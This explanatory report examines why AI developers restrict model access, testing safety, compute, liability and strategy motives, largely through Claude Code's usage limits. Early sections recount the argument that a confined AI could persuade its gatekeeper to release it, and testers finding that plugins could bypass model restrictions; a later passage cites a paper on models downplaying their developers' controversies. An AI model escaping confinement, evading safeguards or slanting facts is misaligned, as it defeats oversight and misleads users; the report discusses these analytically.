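# Why AI developers restricted access to their models: safety, compute cost, liability or product strategy

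## The restrictions and the reasons developers gave

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, cap how much each customer may use, admit people to new products in batches, withhold some models from the public, and keep the models themselves on their own servers. Well-known cases range from OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in 2019 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026. The developers have often called these limits safety measures. Critics reply that the companies were short of computing power, wary of lawsuits, or protecting a lead over competitors.

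### The expectation of isolated AI

Many people who wrote about AI risk before such products existed expected far tighter limits. In 2002 Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, presented, as a dialogue, one proposal to keep the AI in "sealed hardware", with a single channel to its programmers, until they were convinced that it was safe. He thought the plan would fail because a clever enough AI would persuade its human gatekeeper to release it, and he tested this in two role-played conversations that year. The dispute was about whether confinement would work, and hardly touched on whether developers would attempt it. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), a paper on isolating artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities about as broad as a person's), still assumed that developers would be willing to contain their systems. It urged early work on containment so that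 researchers would have time to build it into their infrastructure and workflows.

Developers did not follow the older advice to keep powerful AI contained. The physicist Max Tegmark summarized that advice as four things not to do with such AI: teach it to code, connect it to the internet, give it a public API (an interface that lets other people's programs send it requests), or start an arms race. *Four Don’t Dos That We Already Did With AI*, an essay about his list, points out that all four had already happened. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, to which Yudkowsky contributed, now calls the idea of boxing "quaint". It argues that companies have commercial reasons not to box their AI, since a model that can read email and search the web earns more than one that cannot, and a company that kept its AI sealed would lose ground to a more reckless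 one.

In March 2023 OpenAI connected its chatbot ChatGPT to a web browser, a tool for running code, and outside services such as Expedia and Instacart, but it still kept some limits. Users had been asking for these connections since the chatbot's launch, according to OpenAI's announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023). The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, the code ran without internet access, and OpenAI admitted users gradually from a waitlist. OpenAI gave safety reasons for the limits. Its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and bypass the model's restrictions. The same safety passage mentions a cap on each session's computing resources, which would have saved OpenAI money whatever its purpose.

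### Five kinds of restriction

A *rate limit* caps how much one customer may use a model in a given period. Developers measure use in requests or in tokens, pieces of text roughly the length of a short word. OpenAI's current developer documentation gives the example of a customer allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute. That customer would reach the limit by sending 20 short messages within a minute, even with nearly all the tokens unused.

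A *waitlist* is a queue from which a developer admits users to a product in batches, as OpenAI did with plugins. A *staged release* gives access in steps, by model size, group of users or level of capability. OpenAI later used the term in a comment to a US government agency to describe how it had released the GPT-2 family of models gradually, with time to assess the effects of each stage. The two often overlap, because the first batch of users from a waitlist can be a stage of the release.

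A *sandbox default* is a setting that confines an AI agent (a model that takes actions such as editing files or running programs) until the user changes it. A typical example is a coding agent that starts without network access and has to ask before going online. A similar early restriction kept ChatGPT's code tool offline. OpenAI conceded that the lack of internet access made the tool less useful, but called this the right trade-off to begin with. The sandbox is the restriction closest to the sealed box because it confines the model itself, while rate limits and waitlists mostly restrict the customer.

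A trained model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Closed weights* are weights the developer keeps private. ChatGPT users, for example, send their questions to OpenAI's servers and never hold a copy of the model. With *open weights*, the developer publishes the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards.

### Why every answer costs money

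An extra copy of a word processor costs its maker almost nothing, but every answer from a large AI model uses chips and power in a data centre. The chips process the request and then produce the reply token by token. Engineers call running a trained model *inference*, to distinguish it from training. They call the chips, data centres and power together *compute*.

Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, report from the company's stock-market prospectus that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026, 135% more than a year earlier. Revenue in the same half-year was $16.28 billion. On those figures, the average answer earned several times what it cost to produce, so expense per answer is a weak reason for turning paying customers away, although heavy users on a flat subscription may cost more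 than they pay. A shortage of computing capacity is a better reason. Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for the research and development of future models, and wherever the same chips can do either job, serving customers leaves less capacity for research.

Developers cannot quickly add computing capacity when demand jumps. A data centre needs contracts, construction and a power connection before it can operate, so developers have to order well ahead and guess how much they will need. Herrera and Kahn write that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing. It must pay for much of this however little its customers use, and many of those customers can cut back or leave at short notice. If Anthropic orders too much, it pays for idle machines. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* listed its options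 if it orders too little: limit usage, delay new customers, or look for scarcer and possibly more expensive compute elsewhere. The first two amount to a rate limit and something very like a waitlist, and even a developer with no safety concerns would sometimes need both.

### Four candidate motives

A restriction made for *safety* is meant to protect people outside the company. Someone might use the model for fraud or a cyberattack, or the model might do damage that nobody asked for.

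Restricting access because of *compute cost* keeps the service running for existing customers, limits spending and leaves chips free for research. The term covers shortage as well as price, since a company with plenty of money can still run short of chips.

Developers concerned about *liability* restrict access to protect themselves from lawsuits and regulators. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), a post on security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, accuses US companies of limiting access to their most sophisticated models because they fear that the government will otherwise ban them. Concerns about liability and safety often lead to the same precaution. They differ when a harm is serious but no court or regulator would hold the developer responsible, or when a trivial harm could bring an expensive lawsuit.

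*Product strategy* protects the company's position in the market. A developer may want to be the only seller of its model, to favour important partners, or to build interest before a launch. It may also want secrecy, because competitors learn less from a model they cannot inspect. Some restrictions hinder *distillation*, the practice of training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

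Outsiders often can't tell why a developer restricted a model, because a single restriction can serve safety, compute cost, liability and product strategy at once. A waitlist lets a developer watch a small group for signs of misuse. It also keeps demand within what the available chips can handle, limits how many people a faulty product can hurt before someone finds the fault, and makes the product look desirable. Closed weights are a little easier to interpret, because saving compute is a poor explanation for them. Publishing the weights would let other people run the model on hardware they pay for.

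### What OpenAI told its customers

Developers usually give a mix of these motives, and OpenAI has been fairly open about its own. In June 2020 it began to offer GPT-3, the much more capable successor to GPT-2, through an API and kept the weights private. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) opened by contrasting this plan with the company's earlier decision to withhold a text generator for fear of misuse. In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over open-sourcing. Its developer documentation gives three more for having rate limits.

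| Restriction | Reason OpenAI gave | Motive it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Closed weights (GPT-3, 2020) | Sales help pay for research, safety and policy work | Product strategy |
| Closed weights (GPT-3, 2020) | The models are very expensive to run, so few outsiders could use them | Compute cost, but the outsiders' |
| Closed weights (GPT-3, 2020) | OpenAI can respond to misuse and change who has access | Safety |
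| Rate limits (current) | They stop a malicious user from flooding the service | Compute cost, with some safety |
| Rate limits (current) | One heavy user should not slow the service for the rest | Compute cost |
| Rate limits (current) | They keep the total load on the servers manageable | Compute cost |

Of the reasons OpenAI gave in 2020, revenue and misuse explain why it kept GPT-3's weights private, but the expense of running the model does not. If OpenAI had published the weights, any well-equipped firm could have sold the same service, and OpenAI could no longer have cut off a spammer. The expense explains why small businesses would welcome an API, but not why OpenAI should keep the weights from a university or a large company that could afford the hardware. OpenAI could have published the weights and sold access as well.

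OpenAI backed its misuse argument by reviewing each customer's application before it went live. It asked how risky and open-ended the application was, who would use it and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. It also promised to end access for harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (campaigns that fake grassroots support). Reviews take up staff time and turn some customers away, so the safety reason had some substance, even if the reviews also spared OpenAI embarrassment. OpenAI explained the contrast with GPT-2 by saying that malicious use is hard to prevent after a model is public, whereas an API limits the model to approved customers and uses. This position is coherent, though the choice it treats as safer also brought in money.

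The rate-limit documentation is much more about compute. OpenAI lists protection against "abuse or misuse" first, but its example is an attacker who tries to overload the API, which threatens the service more than the public. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI addresses wider misuse by advising businesses that build on its models to cap each person's use, as a guard against automated, high-volume misuse, and to be careful about automated posting on social media. However, OpenAI raises its own caps automatically as a customer's total purchases reach set thresholds. Payment records may make a customer easier to trace, but spending is a much better measure of commercial value than of trustworthiness. OpenAI decides separately which models a customer may use, so reaching a threshold does not give access to all of them, and a worry about dangerous abilities would more naturally affect that decision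 than the caps.

Neither document gives fear of lawsuits or competitors as a reason. But a company gains nothing by telling its customers that it is afraid of being sued or copied, so the omission is weak evidence that it had no such fears. Official explanations are better evidence of the motives a company does state.

### Motive and effect

A developer's reason for imposing a restriction doesn't determine whether the restriction reduces risk. A cap that a company introduces because it has run out of chips will also slow down someone who wants to generate a million spam messages. Limits on dangerous abilities can hamper the people who defend against them. Schneier on Security describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came under attack and could not get help from the most advanced OpenAI and Anthropic models, because both developers limit what their models will do in cybersecurity.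 Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The limits would have had the same effect whether the two developers imposed them out of concern for the public or, as Schneier on Security says, out of fear of a ban.

Someone can measure whether a restriction works today without knowing the developer's motive, but the motive helps predict whether the restriction will last. A developer that is short of chips and limits access to a model for that reason has good reason to lift the limit when new chips arrive, even if the model is no less dangerous.

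## How to tell a safety motive from the others

On any one day, a waitlist or a cap looks much the same whatever the developer's reason for it. An observer can learn more from how the limit changes over time, whom it stops and what the company gives up by imposing it. Political scientists use this sort of evidence to explain single events, a method they call process tracing. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, compares it to a doctor diagnosing a patient or a detective investigating a crime.

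### What to expect from each motive

If a developer restricts a model for safety, the restriction should apply to the abilities and users most likely to cause harm. It should loosen when the developer has better safeguards or finds the model less dangerous than it feared. New chips and a customer's willingness to pay should not affect it.

If a developer restricts access because it is short of compute, the limits should depend on how much people use a model and hardly at all on what they use it for. They should be tightest for the heaviest users and the models that are most expensive to run, and loosen as capacity grows. If the developer fears liability, the limits should follow the law, so they might appear after a lawsuit or apply in one country and not another. If the motive is product strategy, the limits should change when a competitor's release makes them pointless or expensive to keep.

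### Six tests

The *capacity test* is whether the limit loosens when the developer gets more compute. An observer needs to know when the new chips began serving customers and when the limit changed. The first date is easy to get wrong because companies announce data-centre deals long before the machines run. A limit that tightens when demand jumps, with no change in the model, also suggests a compute shortage. If the limit stays after the chips arrive, a shortage becomes a less likely explanation, but the developer may have used the new chips for research.

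The *rival test* is whether a developer loosens a limit when a competitor releases a similar model. It is a less reliable sign of commercial motives than it looks, because a developer that cared only about safety might also loosen the limit. Withholding a dangerous ability protects the public less once people can get it from another company. It helps to check what the competitor's model can do. If it is popular but lacks the ability that supposedly justified the limit, loosening the limit suggests a commercial motive, because the market has changed but the danger has not.

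The *legal test* is whether the limit follows lawsuits or pressure from regulators, or differs by jurisdiction. Occasionally the developer states the reason itself. In June 2026 OpenAI at first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations that the US government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis from a risk-intelligence company, says OpenAI confirmed that it was acting under pressure from the Trump administration. OpenAI added that it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default. OpenAI's own safety concerns were therefore probably not the reason for the limit, although the government may have had safety reasons for asking.

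The *scope test* is whether the limit blocks dangerous requests, expensive ones, or ones that would help a competitor. A limit that customers can pay to get past is weaker evidence of a safety motive, because a fee stops people without money but not a well-funded criminal. A paid route with identity checks is harder to interpret, because the checks may be a real safeguard. One model can have limits of different kinds. *Fable 5's Hidden Throttling, Amodei's Regulatory Bombshell, and the OpenAI-Anthropic Price War* (2026), a newsletter from Ambient Advantage, cites the system card (the developer's published account of a model's abilities, risks and testing) for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in reporting that the model reroutes cybersecurity queries and silently throttles requests related to building competing frontier language models. The rerouting fits a safety motive, since cyberattacks are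 a recognised danger. The throttle protects Anthropic's sales, though a company that feared a race to build ever stronger AI might want it too. It would help to know whether the throttle also catches equally risky work by people who do not compete with Anthropic.

The *cost test* asks whether the developer loses money by limiting access. The loss is measured against what the company could otherwise have sold, so a company with no spare chips loses nothing by turning away customers it could not have served. The test is easier to apply when a particular buyer threatens to leave. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a directive of 5 June that told US agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A developer that kept such limits after that date was risking revenue, so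 short-term profit is a poor explanation for keeping them. Declining a costly limit is weaker evidence of motive, because a developer may be sincerely worried about safety and still fear falling behind a less careful competitor.

The last test is the *document test*, which checks whether private records match the public reason. Emails and board minutes are valuable because their writers were usually not addressing the public. Even so, one executive's message may not represent the company, and lawyers choose which exhibits to file. If the records don't mention safety, that is only weak evidence that safety wasn't a motive, because a few dozen emails from a contract dispute cover very little of what a company's staff said to one another. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, from a British education-research centre, borrows an example in which a search gives stronger evidence. Someone who feels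 in a pocket for change and finds none has strong evidence that there is none, because the search covered the whole pocket.

Bennett calls evidence a *smoking gun* if finding it greatly strengthens an explanation but not finding it barely weakens the explanation. An email proposing to describe a chip shortage as a safety measure would be a smoking gun for the capacity motive. In his example, someone gives an explanation a 40% chance of being true, and expects to find the evidence 20% of the time if it is true and 5% of the time if it is false. Finding the evidence raises the explanation's probability to 73%, while not finding it lowers the probability only to 36%. With a *hoop test*, failing badly weakens an explanation, but passing helps it little. Whether the company was short of chips is a hoop test for the capacity motive. If the company had idle machines, a shortage is unlikely to explain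 the limit, but shortages are common enough among AI developers that finding one doesn't show that it caused the limit.

### The odds on an invented cap

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence. For two competing explanations, its simplest form uses odds:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under explanation A ÷ probability under explanation B)*

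The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. When it equals 1, the evidence is equally likely under both explanations and doesn't favour either. Bennett points out that evidence consistent with a theory can still lower its probability by fitting a competing theory better. For example, a waitlist is consistent with a safety motive, but if companies short of chips use waitlists more often than companies worried about misuse, seeing one should move an observer slightly towards a chip shortage as the explanation.

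Suppose a company caps each customer at 100 requests a day and says the cap prevents misuse. An observer considers capacity and safety equally likely as the motive, so the odds start at 1 to 1. The company then doubles the cap on the day new chips arrive. The observer gives this timing a probability of 0.6 if the motive was capacity and 0.1 if it was safety, a ratio of 6. The company also sells extra use above the cap, and the observer gives this a probability of 0.7 if the motive was capacity and 0.2 if it was safety, a ratio of 3.5.

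*1 × 6 × 3.5 = 21*

The odds are now 21 to 1 in favour of capacity. That is a probability of 21/22, or about 95%.

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has counted enough real caps to replace them. Medical researchers can often take such probabilities from many earlier cases, but Bennett concedes that social scientists usually have to start with subjective guesses. Some of his colleagues think that putting numbers on these guesses conveys false precision. Bennett replies that people who weigh evidence make these assumptions anyway, and that writing them down lets others challenge them. In the cap example, someone who started at 10 to 1 in favour of safety would finish at only 2.1 to 1 in favour of capacity, or 68%, and could see that the disagreement lay in the starting odds.

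The observer should multiply the two ratios only if the sale of extra use is still new evidence after learning about the doubling. If companies tend to publish a new price list whenever they raise a cap, an observer who has seen the doubling should half expect the sale, and might put its probability at 0.8 if the motive was capacity and 0.6 if it was safety. The ratio for the sale then falls from 3.5 to about 1.3, and the final odds fall to 8 to 1, or 89%. If one fact wholly determines another, the second adds no evidence, as when five news stories are all based on one press release.

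A more serious weakness is that the calculation compares only capacity and safety. A company following a product strategy might well time a generous-looking increase for the opening of a data centre (a probability of, say, 0.3) and would very probably sell extra use (0.9). Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.27, compared with 0.42 for capacity and 0.02 for safety. If all three motives start equally likely, the resulting probabilities are 59% for capacity, 38% for product strategy and just under 3% for safety. The evidence still makes safety an unlikely motive for the cap, but the observer can no longer be confident that capacity was the motive.

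### Where the tests fail

All these calculations treat the motives as mutually exclusive, which Bennett calls a simplification. He points out that a sneeze may come from an allergy, a cold, bright light or some combination, so finding a bright light does not rule out a cold. The *2019 Addendum To accompany David Collier's 2011 Process Tracing Article* (2019) likewise treats mutual exclusion as only one of four ways competing explanations can be related.

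The hardest case for the tests is a restriction with several motives, each sufficient by itself. Suppose a company lacks the chips for a public launch and also believes that a public launch would be dangerous. Either reason alone would make it hold the model back, so there is no single real reason. If new chips arrive and the restriction stays, an observer may wrongly conclude that the shortage never mattered. The observer can infer only that something else was enough to keep the restriction in place at that point. If the restriction had ended that day and nothing else had changed, the observer could fairly have concluded that no other motive was strong enough to sustain it.

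Sincere belief can also coincide with self-interest. People who run a company that sells access to a closed model may honestly think that selling access is the safest arrangement, as OpenAI argued for GPT-3. Their private emails would then match their public statements, so the document test would reveal no deception. It also would not show whether they had failed to examine the belief closely because it was so convenient. The cost test is more useful here, but only if safety and profit at some point require different decisions.

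Treating a benefit as proof of intent is the opposite mistake, and it is just as easy to make. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a paper about AI models that downplay their own developers' controversies, considers two explanations. The companies may have trained or instructed the models to protect their reputations, or they may have made development choices for other purposes, with this predictable side effect. Likewise, a developer whose restriction hurts competitors may have intended that effect or may have restricted access for another reason.

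Motives also change. A developer might open a waitlist because it has too few chips, then keep it because some users turn out to be committing fraud. Or it might limit access over a safety concern, then keep the limit because customers like feeling selected. An email from the month of launch is poor evidence of why a limit still exists two years later, so researchers have to apply the tests separately to the decision to start a limit and to each decision to keep it.

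With so many possible motives, a determined person can defend almost any explanation against contrary evidence. If the chips arrive and the cap stays, someone who attributes the cap to a shortage can say that the new chips went into training, which may be true. TASO advises that the more someone alters a hypothesis to fit contrary evidence, the more it needs a new test. Here, the revised explanation implies that research spending rose at about that time, which an outsider may be able to check.

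### Costly signals and what restraint can buy

A developer's statement that it cares about safety is weak evidence, because a developer with other motives would also like people to believe it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political-science paper, describes the general problem that signals lack credibility when others know the sender has a reason to mislead. A *costly signal* avoids this problem because it is an act that someone without the claimed motive would lose too much by taking.

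*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the idea of costly signals to AI. One of its authors, Helen Toner, was then on OpenAI's board. CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that will bring the sender political, reputational or monetary losses if it backs down or fails to deliver. The brief distinguishes four mechanisms by when the sender incurs the losses.

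| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public commitment | Promises to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, in place of the present | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance of earning some back | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

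The brief's two company examples are OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in 2023, and researchers interested in the model's risks received it well. But OpenAI had launched ChatGPT four months earlier, and competitors had responded by speeding up or bypassing their own safety and ethics reviews. Google created a "green lane" for faster releases. According to the brief, the launch overshadowed the card. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) supports considering a company's wider conduct, arguing that organisations send signals through their everyday business as well as their formal commitments. A restriction on one model is therefore weaker evidence of caution if the same developer is rushing to release another.

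Anthropic is the brief's favourable example because it gave up possible revenue by holding back its first Claude chatbot until another company had released a comparable product. The brief counts the lost revenue as an installment cost and says Anthropic aimed to promote industry norms, not to recover the money through a larger market share. But the signal was supposed to demonstrate that aim, and the lost revenue alone does not.

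The main objection is that restraint can earn a developer a reputation that is worth money. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, writes about states, but his reasoning carries over. He argues that a signal's credibility depends on its *net* cost to a dishonest sender. Suppose a delay costs a developer $50 million in sales. If looking careful brings in staff, investors and customers worth $20 million, a developer indifferent to safety would lose $30 million by delaying, so the delay is good evidence of a safety motive. If looking careful is worth $80 million, the indifferent developer would also delay, for profit, so an observer learns almost nothing from the delay. Outsiders can sometimes estimate the lost sales but seldom the value of the reputation.

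A reputation for caution plausibly helps with hiring. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI safety team, left the company complaining that management had not given his team the promised resources, and then joined Anthropic. One researcher's move is weak evidence of how much a company gained by delaying a chatbot, but a company competing for such people has a commercial reason to be seen holding back its models.

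Public commitments can help distinguish honest developers from dishonest ones only if someone is willing to penalize broken promises. An honest developer then loses nothing by committing, because it keeps its promise, while a dishonest one has to expect a penalty. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for abandoning reassurances than for abandoning threats, or did not punish them at all. An AI developer's customers have even less reason to object when it lifts a limit, since many of them wanted more access.

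Restraint also requires little sacrifice from a company with little to lose. Yoder observes that rising states often cooperate while they are weak, whatever their goals, and may change their behaviour once they are strong enough to do as they like. A young AI company with few chips and few customers is in a similar position. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises one critic's charge that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. The critic says that Anthropic abandoned this restraint with Claude 3 Opus and its successors. If the charge is right, the early restraint helped Anthropic attract money and staff, but was a poor guide to what the company would do once it could compete for the lead.

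## Rate limits and the shortage of computing power

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can work on a software project unattended for hours. Anthropic includes it in flat-rate subscriptions that cost $20 to $200 a month, so a subscriber who runs it all night pays the same as someone on the same plan who opens it twice a week. The company has repeatedly changed how much these subscribers may use and has usually explained why, which makes Claude Code a good first case for the six tests.

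### Claude Code's limits, 2025–26

Until the summer of 2025, Anthropic's subscribers had a single usage cap, which reset every five hours. In July the company announced a second, weekly cap, which would start on 28 August and which it expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. In its email to subscribers, which someone posted online as *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, Anthropic said that some people were sharing accounts or reselling access, that others were running Claude in the background 24 hours a day, and that both strained capacity for everyone. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI models, quoted a company post about one user who had consumed "tens of thousands" in model usage on a $200 plan.

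VentureBeat reported that most subscribers on that plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week of Sonnet 4, a mid-sized model, and 24 to 40 hours of the larger Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so a subscriber could use up the Sonnet allowance only by running multiple sessions at once. Anyone who reached the cap could buy more usage at the standard API price.

On the scope test, this is a limit on expensive use. The allowance depended on the model and how long it ran, not on the task, and subscribers could pay to continue. Anthropic wrote of round-the-clock use, "These uses are remarkable and we want to enable them," although there is an obvious safety reason to cap an agent that works all night with nobody watching it. Anthropic objected to reselling because it slowed the service for other people, though reselling is also a safety problem, because a developer can't ban a fraudster whose name only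 the reseller knows.

In March 2026 Anthropic tried to move demand to quieter hours. Between 13 and 28 March, its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) doubled the five-hour allowance for use outside 5 to 11 am Pacific time on weekdays. Before the offer ended, Anthropic also made sessions during those six hours use up their allowance faster. An employee explained the change in a thread on X after days of complaints, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). About 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before. Subscribers to the $20 Pro plan were affected most, while only about 2% of those on the largest plan would notice a difference. Some heavy users posted screenshots of five-hour limits reached in 20 minutes.

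The hours when the limits were tighter are the best evidence in this history that the motive was a shortage of computing power. From 5 to 11 am in California, it is working time on the American east coast and afternoon in Britain, so many customers are busy at once. A phishing email does the same damage at any hour, so a developer worried about misuse would have no reason to relax its limits at night.

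On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* gives that capacity as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, available within the month. Anthropic also doubled the five-hour limits on paid plans, ended the peak-hour reduction and considerably raised the API limits for Opus models, all effective that day. According to SpaceX's prospectus, cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity across two clusters of data centres.

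The capacity test depends on when new chips began serving customers, and some of these may still have been weeks away when the limits rose. Anthropic may already have had enough capacity to begin raising them, or been willing to keep less in reserve. Its explanation is more useful than the timing. Anthropic wrote that this deal and other recent ones had enabled it to raise the limits, and so more or less conceded that a lack of capacity had kept them low.

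Not all of the increases lasted. On 13 May, Anthropic raised the weekly limit by 50% (*Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026). The increase was meant to be temporary, but Anthropic kept extending it. When it announced the fourth extension on 18 August, it said that it hoped to make the increase permanent, but also that capacity might be tight in the coming weeks (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*). Eleven days later, Anthropic announced a permanent increase of 25%, to begin on 14 September. Reece (2026), a blogger who reproduced the notice, had to read it several times before he realized that the limit would fall. If the standard limit was 100, subscribers had been getting 150 since May and would now get 125, a cut that Anthropic itself put at 17%.

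paddo (2026), in *The Raise That Is a Cut*, argues that a promotion lasting four months becomes the product, so subscribers naturally took 150 as their baseline. For Anthropic a temporary offer had the advantage that it could retreat without breaking a promise. That would suit a company unsure how many chips it could spare, though shops with plenty of stock use temporary offers too.

In October Anthropic removed the five-hour cap for verified subscribers on the $200 plan but left the weekly allowance unchanged. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported that more recently created accounts could remain under the cap. This change is harder to interpret than the others because verification might deter resellers or people intending more harmful misuse, but only the customers who paid most benefited.

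The May increase and the sale of extra use closely resemble the hypothetical cap that doubles on the day new chips arrive, where the probabilities were 59% for capacity, 38% for product strategy and just under 3% for safety. Peak-hour limits help distinguish capacity from product strategy. Suppose the probability of such limits is 0.5 if the motive was capacity, 0.1 if it was product strategy and 0.02 if it was safety. These are again guesses, but they change the result to about 88% for capacity, 11% for product strategy and well under 1% for safety. Anthropic would presumably not dispute the low figure for safety, since it never presented the Claude Code caps as a safeguard.

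### How short of compute Anthropic was

On the day of the SpaceX announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an audience of developers that the company had planned for tenfold growth and had seen something closer to eightyfold, in both revenue and usage. The remark, which Gergely Orosz quotes in *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?*, leaves the period unclear. Herrera and Kahn report that revenue rose 1,300% in the first half of 2026, to 14 times the figure a year earlier, so Amodei must have been using a different period or measure. If usage grew in step with revenue, a company that had bought enough chips for tenfold growth would have about 70% of what it needed after fourteenfold growth, but only an eighth after eightyfold growth.

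Orosz wonders whether the shortage also explains other things that annoyed programmers that spring, including a weaker Claude Code, bans on corporate accounts without warning, and the removal of Claude Code from some $20 subscriptions. All of these would have saved compute, but banning an account does so whatever the reason for the ban, so the saving alone is little evidence of why Anthropic banned the accounts.

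Money alone could not end the shortage quickly. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) notes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it and could put their own needs first. Anthropic kept signing deals with SpaceX until October, for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, and cut the weekly limit while it was still signing them.

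The word "shortage" does hide a choice, however. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher who formerly led compute research at a centre of the think tank RAND, mentioned in an interview for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* recent reports that something like 60% of AI companies' compute went to research and development. Anthropic's accounts suggest a similar or larger share. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, puts all its compute and infrastructure costs in the first half of 2026 at 55% of revenue, or about $9 billion. Serving tokens to customers cost $2.4 billion, a little over a quarter of that. (Herrera and Kahn's figure for research alone, $9.7 billion, is larger than Zinner's total, so the two must be counting differently. On their figures customers' share is smaller still.)

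Anthropic could therefore have eased the March limits by moving chips from research to the service, at least where the same machines can do both jobs. It had enough compute for its subscribers or for its research plans, but not for both. The caps kept compute available for developing the next model as well as for running the service, so they were partly a matter of product strategy even if every statement about tight capacity was true. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, criticize the prospectus for leaving out important operating figures. Outsiders would need some of those figures to see how the company divides its chips from month to month.

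### What a $200 subscription costs to serve

SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, bought every paid plan from OpenAI and Anthropic and ran long coding tasks on each until it hit the weekly cap. It then calculated what the tokens it had used would have cost at API prices, as Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'* explains. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, quotes the firm's finding that a fully used $200 plan provides $8,000 of Claude tokens, or $14,000 of tokens for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Those amounts are 40 and 70 times the price of the plan.

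People often take these numbers as the size of the developers' losses. They are list prices, though, and a developer's cost is lower. A rough calculation for one subscriber is:

*monthly profit or loss = fee − (list value of tokens used × cost of serving as a share of list price)*

Anthropic does not publish that share, but it is probably below 15%. According to its accounts, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens, about 15% of its revenue, and its revenue would have been higher if every customer had paid list price. The table uses 15% and, as a guess at a low figure, 5%. The smaller user in the table is Willison, who calls himself moderately heavy. He calculated in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that he had used $1,199.79 of Claude tokens in 30 days on a $100 plan.

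| Subscriber | Fee | Tokens at list price | Cost to Anthropic at 15% | Cost to Anthropic at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | $100 | $1,200 | $180 | $60 |
| SemiAnalysis at the cap | $200 | $8,000 | $1,200 | $400 |

Anthropic loses money on a subscriber who reaches the cap whether serving tokens costs it 5% or 15% of their list price. On Willison's usage, it loses $80 at 15% and makes $40 at 5%. On the $200 plan, it breaks even at about $1,300 of list-price tokens at 15% and $4,000 at 5%. Since Anthropic expected the original weekly cap to affect fewer than one subscriber in twenty, the plans may well make money overall. SemiAnalysis measured how much the heaviest users can consume, so its test doesn't show what an ordinary subscriber costs.

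Accounting cost is also the wrong measure when the chips are full, because it leaves out lost sales. Zinner notes that Anthropic's compute costs did not rise and fall with demand in this period. A subscriber's tokens at three in the morning therefore cost it almost nothing extra. At a busy hour they may displace a business customer who would have paid list price, and then the real cost of the $8,000 of tokens could be close to $8,000. SemiAnalysis expected compute to constrain Anthropic's growth and reasoned that more compute meant more revenue, which implies that buyers were waiting. The March limits make commercial sense for the same reason, since moving a coding job from morning to night freed capacity that Anthropic could sell without buying more chips.

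Thompson argues that both companies offer the subsidy to win developers' loyalty and to collect records of real use that can improve their models. If so, a heavy subscriber is worth more to Anthropic than the $200 they pay, and Anthropic has set the cap roughly where it thinks that extra value runs out. Whether or not he is right, the low price is a product strategy, and the cap limits its cost.

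### Why companies ration instead of raising prices

Heim traces rate limits to the internet's custom of flat monthly fees. Since every AI answer costs money to produce, a flat fee has to come with some limit. An economist would expect a company with too many customers to charge more. Heim thinks AI companies will eventually do so, but that for now they prefer rate limits "so everybody gets the experience".

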